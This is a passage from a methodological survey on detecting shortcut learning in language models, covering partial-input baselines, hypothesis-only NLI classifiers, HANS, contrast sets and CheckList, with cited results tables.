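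Without these 32 answers, the ratio between the inspector and the people falls from 1.8 to 1.4, so the faulty translations explain about half of the excess. Beesetty reports a lower ratio, 1.17, after leaving out the two problems in every language, but this also removes 25 answers to sound translations, on which the inspector found collapse far more often than the people did. Most of those were in Telugu, which Beesetty had reviewed personally. Even without the two problems, κ was only 0.18, so the translations did not cause most of the disagreement about individual answers.

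Beesetty's automatic comparison of the numbers in all the translations had missed the error because every number in the puppy problems was intact. It did catch a Chinese problem in which a missing quantity changed the answer from 40 empty apartments to 500. Only reading the puppy problems revealed what was missing, and the disagreement between people and the inspector showed which items to read.

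The study covers one category, one original prompt and a narrow set of problems, so other error taxonomies may be more stable. But changing the order of the tests requires no new labels, so any study that uses ordered tests to give each failure a single label should report what happens when the order changes.

### From a pattern to a cause

Careful coding of errors can show that a model fails more often on some kinds of items and suggest why, but it cannot alone establish that the model used a particular cue, because any item with that cue has other features too.

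Wu and colleagues show the difference with BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model from 2016. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF chose a composer from 1996 named in the same passage. It made 192 errors of this kind, choosing the right type of answer but the wrong name, date or number. An obvious explanation is that other names in the passage distract the model.

BiDAF's correct answers weaken that explanation. It was exactly right on 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, date, number or similar item, and on 79% of those where the passage contained other items of the same type, so the extra candidates hardly affected its accuracy.

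Wu and colleagues then tested whether distractors caused the errors by replacing each wrongly chosen answer in the passage with "#". BiDAF now gave the correct answer in 48% of the 192 cases. In another 29% it chose a different wrong answer, usually of the same type. In the remaining 23% it selected the "#" itself. Distractors therefore contributed to many but not all of these errors, and were not a general weakness of the model.

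An edit of this kind needs a comparison with unedited reruns, because a language model's output can change by chance and an error may disappear even without the edit. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks without changing anything, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time, and labelling failures "unknown" when their cause remains unclear. It also helps to report the explanations that failed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a report format that lists the edits that changed a model's behaviour and those that had no effect.

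A suspected shortcut in NLI can be turned into a prediction in the same way. Suppose a model gets 120 of 300 items containing "not" wrong. It may be treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, or it may simply be bad at negation. These explanations predict different results for each label, as in this invented example with 100 items per label:

| Correct label | Right answers if "not" signals contradiction | Right answers if the model is bad at negation |
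|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 95 | 60 |
| Neutral | 40 | 60 |
| Entailment | 45 | 60 |

Both models have the same accuracy. The clearest sign of the shortcut is the 95 right answers on contradictions, which a sample of errors would leave out. Reading only wrong answers shows where a shortcut fails but misses every item on which it works. It also misses right answers that would change if someone reworded the question slightly. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count such answers as a separate type of failure.

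Even the pattern in the first column does not prove that the model depends on "not", since it might be good at contradictions for other reasons. Comparing these items with contradictions that contain no negation would help, but the two sets could differ in other ways. Researchers have to change the model's input to find out whether it depends on the word.

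## Removing information that the task requires

The most direct way to change a test item is to remove information the task requires, such as the premise in NLI, the passage in reading comprehension or the question in a multiple-choice exam. A partial-input test does this and measures how often a model still answers correctly. For example, the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" has no correct NLI label without a premise, so a model that sees only hypotheses should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. If it does better, a model can get part of the benchmark score without comparing the two sentences.

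Researchers can train a new model on incomplete items to find cues in the dataset, or test an existing model on them to measure how well it performs without the missing part. Neither method shows how a model answers when it has the whole item.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Two groups ran this test on NLI datasets in early 2018. The classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI hypotheses correctly used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Gururangan and colleagues also tried it on MNLI, where it reached 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets and beat the most common label on six of them. These are some of their results:

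| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A program replaced pronouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but they also appeared in SPR, where the hypotheses came from templates. On SPR, the network did without the premises and still beat the best published system, which used them and scored 80.6%. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which a reader can guess is probably true because judges are usually aware of what they are doing. Poliak and colleagues accept that using world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language,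 though it is not what NLI is supposed to test.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored zero on the hard items, so the 72.7% score also suggests that the best model used other information. The hard items probably also have more than their share of wrong or disputed labels, which would lower any model's score.

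If a researcher removes easy items from a dataset by deleting every contradiction that contains "no", the word survives mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Deleting the word from every item instead would leave the measurement intact. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) makes the same distinction for legal exam questions, between deleting a cue from every item and deleting the items that carry it.

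Readers also have to compare the partial score with the full one. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ANLI, and on the second round it scored 42.6% from hypotheses alone and 43.3% from whole items. The small gap means that RoBERTa got almost nothing out of the passages, not that ANLI is easy.

### The argument comprehension test

BERT's score of 77% on a test of argument comprehension is the best-known result to be discredited by this kind of check. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect users to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

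People without training averaged 80%, so BERT seemed to be nearly as good. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, looked for words that gave the answer away. They defined a cue's coverage as the share of items where it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity as the share of those items where that warrant is correct. A rule that follows the cue and otherwise guesses has an accuracy of

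coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) / 2.

Across the whole dataset, "not" had 64% coverage and 61% productivity, which gives an accuracy of 57%. On the test items alone, it had 77% coverage and 52% productivity, which gives an accuracy below 52%. So "not" by itself explains very little of BERT's test score, and BERT must have combined many weaker cues.

When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best result by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, and they took these gains plus the 71% to account for the whole 77%. This sum is unreliable because it uses the best of 20 runs. In the average run, adding either the reason or the claim lowered BERT's accuracy.

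Their second experiment is much stronger. For every item they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the correct one. A model that looks only at the warrants must choose the same warrant both times, so it gets exactly one of each pair right. BERT averaged 50% on the doubled set, and its best run reached 53%. The BERT models trained on this task had evidently not learned to connect the warrants with the claim.

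### Multiple choice without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. The benchmarks offer different numbers of options, so the last column below gives the share of the gap between chance and a perfect score that the model closed.

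| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Several of these benchmarks tried to fix older ones. TruthfulQA cut its options to two after critics showed that picking the odd one out worked well. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, chosen partly because models did worse on it when prompted without the context. After training, though, Qwen3-4B did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it reached 87%. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model, and these seem to differ from the right ones in ways a classifier can learn.

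Without training, Qwen3-4B chose correctly on only 23% of MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone. The 41% accuracy after training shows that the dataset contains exploitable differences, but a model that has never trained on such items may use few of them.

In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 73% to 31% without the documents, so the benchmark mostly does require them. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without the passage, four OLMo models correctly answered 2 to 6% of questions from the first version of SQuAD and 52 to 56% from the second. The second version includes questions with no answer in the passage, and the prompt allowed the reply "unanswerable". The models probably gave that reply by default and were often right, since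 they can't have known ten times as much about the second set.

### When a model works out the missing question

High accuracy from the options alone may involve more skill than it seems to. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy necessary. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%. The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote while answering.

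Some of the strategies were shallow. One model chose "1.5" because it looked like the messiest number. Another, answering a question about a reaction that gives off heat, chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

More often, models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to guess the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one's meaning in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% where it answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question from its options probably takes knowledge of the subject.

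In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to audit 12 benchmarks. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if models solved it from the options alone and could not reconstruct the question. This cut the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The true share may well be higher, because a model can also "reconstruct" a question it has memorised, and the audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. Written explanations are also imperfect evidence of how a model chose its answer, although those in the 2025 study passed several checks.

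### Removing and shuffling words

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed particular kinds of words from both sentences of an NLI item, or shuffled the words, and measured how much accuracy remained. This method is finer-grained than withholding a whole premise or question. They tested eight language models, along with RoBERTa and other older models trained for each task.

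Removing the nouns turns the caption about two dogs into "Two are running through a" and the hypothesis about pets on a couch into "The are sitting on a". A reader could still suspect a contradiction between running and sitting, so some correct answers on damaged items are legitimate. But in earlier experiments, people found many such items difficult or impossible to label.

Damaged text also makes models choose one label more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent label to 52% of intact MNLI items and 87% of those without nouns. Its raw accuracy therefore fell both because information was lost and because its bias towards one label grew. To correct for this bias, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the items from the score the model gave it on each item, then used the label with the highest result.

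Suppose a model's scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction average −2.0, −0.3 and −2.4 on damaged items. One item gets −1.2, −0.5 and −2.6, so the raw answer is neutral. Subtracting the averages gives 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, which changes the answer to entailment, the only label that scored above its average. The correction needs no gold labels, but it needs the model's scores, which Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not provide.

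To compare models that start from different levels, they calculated how much above-chance performance each one retained:

*R* = 100(*s_pert* − *c*) / (*s_clean* − *c*)

Here *s_clean* is accuracy on intact items, *s_pert* is accuracy on damaged ones and *c* is chance. *R* is 100 if the damage doesn't lower accuracy and 0 if accuracy drops to chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI items, where chance is one third, and had an *R* of 63 with every noun removed. Its accuracy without them was therefore 33.3 + 0.63 × (88.9 − 33.3), or about 68%.

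The table gives *R* for MNLI first and then for ANLI, averaged over its three rounds.

| Model | No nouns | Words shuffled | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 72 / 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 52 / 2 | 39 / 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 52 / 2 | 32 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 46 / 15 | 27 / 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 46 / 26 | 26 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 42 / 21 | 29 / 33 |
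| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 32 / 18 | 17 / 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 / 38 | – | – |

Without nouns, the models that answered directly retained 36 to 72% on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. Size made little difference on MNLI, where two OLMo models of different sizes, trained on the same data, have almost the same *R*. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the contrast between MNLI and ANLI comes from the datasets, not the models.

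In the last column, where the premise is removed, three of the six models retained more on ANLI than on MNLI. This is partly because *R* divides by a smaller number when clean accuracy is lower. GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly as far above chance on MNLI (roughly 13 points) as on ANLI (14). ANLI's hypotheses also often concern people and places from Wikipedia, so a model may be able to label some of them correctly from what it learned in training. The contrast between the datasets therefore holds for missing nouns and scrambled word order, but not for every kind of missing information.

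Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not fit the pattern, with an *R* of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI. Reasoning might make a model depend less on the cues in MNLI, but the scoring could also explain much of this result. Grok's figures are raw accuracies, not corrected for answer bias. Without that correction, DeepSeek's *R* on MNLI would have been 22 instead of 49, and its contrast with ANLI would have disappeared. Mistral, the other model that provided no label scores, has the next smallest contrast. The Grok run also covered only 400 items per task, so its *R* on MNLI could easily be off by ten points.

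### Could the models have remembered the items?

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a model that saw it in training might recall the label of a damaged item. Contamination is therefore another possible explanation for high retention, but it is hard to measure. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and counted 13.8% as contaminated. Balepur and colleagues, in the *BenchMarker* audit, used a different search and matching rule and estimated 45% for MMLU.

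Models don't always score higher on contaminated items, either. In the same audit, they averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the others, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the online items. Reddy M and Karmakar found that accuracy on 100 MMLU questions fell by seven points on average when the wording became less direct. But GPT-4o, whose own accuracy didn't fall, wrote the new versions and may have made some of them harder.

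Another common check hides a word and has the model fill it in. Reddy M and Karmakar's models recovered the exact word 47% of the time, and partly on this basis they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. They compared the 47% with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but a good reader can often guess a missing word from its context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran this check on Qwen and found that, on tasks with two sentences, much of the apparent memory was copying from elsewhere in the item. Qwen recovered 43 to 70% of hidden words on these tasks, but only 23 to 35% once they hid words that appeared nowhere else in the item.

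The training data of the OLMo models is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could also search a recent version of it for exact 13-word sequences from the datasets. They found 21% of MNLI's premises, compared with over 70% in the first two rounds of ANLI, which use passages from Wikipedia. They found only 1 to 4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset. Damaging the input reduced performance more on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memory of the source text protected a model.

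They then compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. This is evidence against memory as the main explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models never saw MNLI, because the search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies.

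### Do the cues explain it?

If shortcuts explain the retained accuracy, damaging the input should lower accuracy less on items that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone, as long as the damage leaves the cues in place. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the split into easy and hard items with a new classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI. Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 when the premise was removed.

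They also removed everything except nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never". This time the easy items lost 2 to 4 points more than the hard ones in the two OLMo models and Qwen. The shortcut explanation predicts this reversal, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because "not" is both a cue and often the word that makes a hypothesis a contradiction, so a careful reader would also do worse without it. The 18-point gap without a premise is stronger evidence, because nobody can compare a hypothesis with a missing premise.

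The other five models did not show the full pattern on MNLI. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. These models may use cues that the classifier can't detect, and those with secret training data could also have memorized the items.

### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not tested, wrote most of the hypotheses. For some, they followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for others they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only items where all the volunteers' labels matched it. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52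 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

Having a language model write the hypotheses does not by itself remove cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses labelled 82 to 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, a higher accuracy than on SNLI itself. The new items also contain cues. The hypothesis-only classifier from MNLI reached 65.5% accuracy on those in MNLI's style and 41.9%, still above chance, on those written to avoid cues.

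The table gives *R* for both styles under two kinds of damage.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cues avoided | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
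| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on the other items, at about the same level as on MNLI itself. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested on this version retained less on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Memorization can't explain either result, because the items were new.

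The eight results are not independent, because every model answered the same few hundred items, most of which were labelled by only one volunteer. The two styles also differ in more than their cues. Hypotheses without the cues are longer, and a writer who isn't allowed to use "not" will probably contradict a premise by changing a name or a thing, so removing nouns would delete the word that made the contradiction. The table therefore rules out memory of the items as the cause and makes shortcuts the most likely explanation, but it doesn't completely separate their effect from that of the other differences.

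### Answering from prior knowledge

A model may also not need the evidence because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with passages from research papers. They used 1,519 yes-or-no questions and damaged only the passages.

Models tended to answer "yes" when the passages were damaged, so the researchers measured AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no, and chance is 0.5. Without the passage, five models retained 64 to 89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ, compared with 26 to 51% on MNLI without the premise. A classifier trained on the wording of the BioASQ questions scored 64.5% on recent test questions, slightly below the 64.9% for always giving the more common answer, so the higher retention does not clearly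 make BioASQ the worse benchmark.

The questions therefore contain no obvious surface cues, and the models most likely drew on biomedical knowledge. Keeping only nouns and verbs also had little effect, with the models retaining 83 to 96% of their above-chance AUC. These results would be acceptable for a test of medical knowledge, but BioASQ is a weak test of whether a model reads the evidence it receives, because a model that ignores the passage can do nearly as well. Comparing against a simple classifier takes little compute and is worth doing whenever a large model succeeds on partial input. If the classifier also succeeds, the items contain learnable cues, and if it fails, knowledge or memory becomes a more likely explanation.

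### A solvable benchmark and a shallow model

The main objection to partial-input tests is that a model that can answer from part of the input may still use the rest when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa. They chose 300 SNLI items that simple models had solved, either from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed.

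In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says that she is riding it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the Sahara, which turns a contradiction into an entailment. A model that ignores the premise would give the same answer as before. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the rewritten items, although it had trained on SNLI, which contains artefacts. It did worst, at 42%, on neutral items that had become entailments, so cues still overrode the premise in some cases. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the whole item sometimes rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

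Partial-input tests can also miss shortcuts, since some cues only exist when both parts are present, such as words that a premise and hypothesis share. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) found signs of this in COPA, the dataset about causes and effects. After training on 32 examples, RoBERTa did about equally well on items with cues in the answers alone (78%) and items without them (77%). The paper then separated out the items that models could solve with the words of each answer shuffled. RoBERTa scored 82% on those and 54% on the rest, where guessing gives 50%. The first group may just be easier, since shuffled words still convey a lot of meaning, but a test that withheld the question would not have shown any problem.

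Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's own results support the objection. All eight models scored 93 to 98% on the intact new items without the known cues. The items were easy, because the volunteers' labels had to match the intended ones, and the cue classifier's score of 41.9% shows that a few cues remained. But those cues alone could not produce scores near 93%. These models can draw simple inferences when no familiar shortcut exists, and they also get many MNLI items right when most of the meaning is gone. When the cue and the inference lead to the same label on an intact MNLI item, a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

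## Testing on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Researchers need cue-opposed items, on which a cue and the correct inference lead to different labels, to find out which of the two a model used. Unlike the items in a partial-input test, these contain everything the task requires, so a wrong answer that matches the cue is evidence about how the model treats complete items. The score is also easier to interpret, because if two-label items are simply too hard for a model, it should do about as well as guessing, while a model that follows the cue should do far worse.

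### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. The training data encourages this shortcut, because among examples where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and only 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

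They built the HANS dataset to test three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns show BERT's accuracy when the premise entails the hypothesis and when it doesn't.

| Heuristic: the premise entails... | Example where it fails | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
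| Subsequence: any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with different words to make 1,000 items, for 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that common sense about who does what to whom would not help. For templates that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training items. HANS has only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "not entailed".

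BERT scored 84% on MNLI but averaged only about 55% over the six parts of HANS. The scores for each label show that it nearly always answered "entailment" rather than guessing. It got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

The figures vary between training runs. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the same version of BERT on MNLI three times, and its accuracy on non-entailed overlap items averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. RoBERTa-base reached 80.5% on those items but only 30% on the subsequence items and 41% on the constituent items, so its gain on the broadest heuristic didn't fully carry over to the narrower ones.

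HANS shows which rule BERT followed after training on MNLI, not what BERT can learn. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS. But when they left entailed passives out of the added items and kept non-entailed ones in, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". A high score on a challenge set is therefore weak evidence of understanding if the model has trained on similar items, since it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

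### Contrast sets

Templates produce many items but rather stilted ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed editing real test items instead. An expert edits an item slightly so that the correct answer changes but most of the wording, including any artefacts, stays the same. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Before editing, the experts should list the abilities they want to test. They should not look at a model's answers while editing, or the set will reflect that model's quirks.

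Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every item right. A model that never changes its answer after a label-changing edit has a consistency of zero, however well it does on the originals.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, mostly taking one to three minutes per edit. They also tested themselves on four of the ten, and no one answered items they had written themselves. The table gives scores on the original and edited items.

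| Dataset | Model | People | Model's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8, 84.2 | 94.3, 93.9 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum (for or against a claim) | 90.3, 85.7 | 91.5, 90.3 | 78.8 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5, 55.4 | 95.2, 88.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7, 32.5 | 76.0, 73.0 | 17.6 |

Model scores fell more than human scores on all four datasets. But on Quoref, human scores also fell 6.8 points, so perhaps nearly half of the model's 15-point drop came from items that were harder or had more errors. The human samples could be as small as 100 items, so the human scores are uncertain by several points.

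The clearest case of rule-following was in a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs. It had apparently learned which of the two earlier words a "with" phrase usually belongs to, and it mostly gave that answer regardless of what came after "with".

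Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one, because an expert can write only a few of the possible edits. A model may pass them all while relying on a cue that none of them changes.

### CheckList and its templates

In software testing, engineers check that a program produces the right output for many small, specific inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this to language models in a method called CheckList. The tester lists relevant abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

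- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, usually from a template such as "I {didn't, can't say I} {love, like} the {food, flight}."
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

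The invariance and directional tests don't need gold labels because they compare a model's answers with each other. Each test produces a failure rate.

BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark of film-review sentiment. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%, a gap of almost 80 points between models that were only about two points apart on the benchmark. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90 to 100% of these sentences.

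Some failures reflect the test more than the model. BERT also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data contained only positive and negative reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, a range its training had not taught it to use.

### One item, three tests

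The caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". General words such as "animals" and "outdoors" are also cues to entailment in SNLI, so a model could answer correctly from the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis stays the same in all of these tests.

| Test | New premise | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast edit | Two dogs are running through a hallway. | Contradiction |
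| Meaning-preserving edit | A pair of dogs is running through a field. | Entailment |
| Template | Two {dogs, goats, horses} are running through a {field, meadow, hallway, kitchen}. | Depends on the place |

If the model still answers "entailment" for the hallway, it has missed a change in meaning. It may be relying on the words in the hypothesis, or it may not have learned to associate hallways with being indoors. If it changes its answer for "a pair of dogs", where the new wording should not matter, that suggests its first answer depended on the exact phrasing.

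A model that ignores premises will pass every meaning-preserving edit of the premise, because its prediction stays the same. Such edits can't detect this shortcut unless they are paired with contrast edits.

Filling the template with ten animals, ten outdoor places and ten indoor places gives 200 items, which show how far a failure extends. If the model gets nearly all the outdoor items right and nearly all the indoor ones wrong, a cue in the hypothesis is a likely explanation. If it fails only on "conservatory", it probably hasn't learned that word. If it fails equally often on both halves, it may be bad at this inference in general.

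The contrast edit also shows how easily an edited label can be wrong. "There are animals outdoors" contradicts the hallway caption only under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, there could be other animals outdoors, and the correct label would be neutral.

### Language models on cue-opposed items

BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on MNLI, including its artefacts. General-purpose language models can answer NLI items from instructions alone, so they might not have learned the same rules. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* with Shortcut Suite, a collection that includes 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. The table gives accuracy in whole percentages. In each pair, the first figure is for entailed items and the second is for non-entailed items.

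| Model | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 97, 100 | 96, 74 | 97, 80 |
| Gemini Pro | 76 | 81, 98 | 89, 49 | 78, 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54 | 99, 42 | 100, 6 | 96, 1 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, shown three examples | 36 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

ChatGLM3 scored on HANS as a model would if it always followed all three heuristics. But it also scored close to chance on ordinary MNLI items, so it was probably answering "entailment" to almost everything. Researchers should check for a default answer before they conclude that a model follows a cue.

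Yuan and colleagues conclude that asking models to reason step by step notably reduces their reliance on shortcuts. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on non-entailed constituent items but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequence items.

They also added irrelevant true statements to MNLI items. Adding a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, while repeating a phrase such as "and red is red" five times lowered it to 67.4%. Much of the drop probably came from adding strange text of any kind. The 13-point difference suggests that negation also did some harm, although the comparison is rough because the repeated phrases appeared in various positions.

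These models are old by 2026 standards, and GPT-4 had already nearly solved the lexical overlap part of HANS. But small models can still do badly. *Gemma 3 1B*, which Google released in 2025, scored 52.3% on HANS, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). That score isn't split by label, so it could come from either guessing or following the heuristics.

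Syllogisms can test for another shortcut, judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" has a believable conclusion that does not follow from the premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored each model's answers against two keys, one for logical validity and one for believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the validity key on 99.6% of items and the believability key on about 52%, so it was clearly following the logic. Six of the 14 models exceeded 95% on validity, so the test is close to solved for strong models. Two small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, matched the believability key more often than the validity key.

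In any test where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it is useful to score the model's answers against both the correct labels and the answers the shortcut would give. The two scores directly measure how well the intended rule and the shortcut each predict the model's answers.

### Finding cues and checking that a model uses them

HANS tests heuristics that its creators had thought of in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for cues:

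1. GPT-4o reads batches of training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as code that returns true or false, for example whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".
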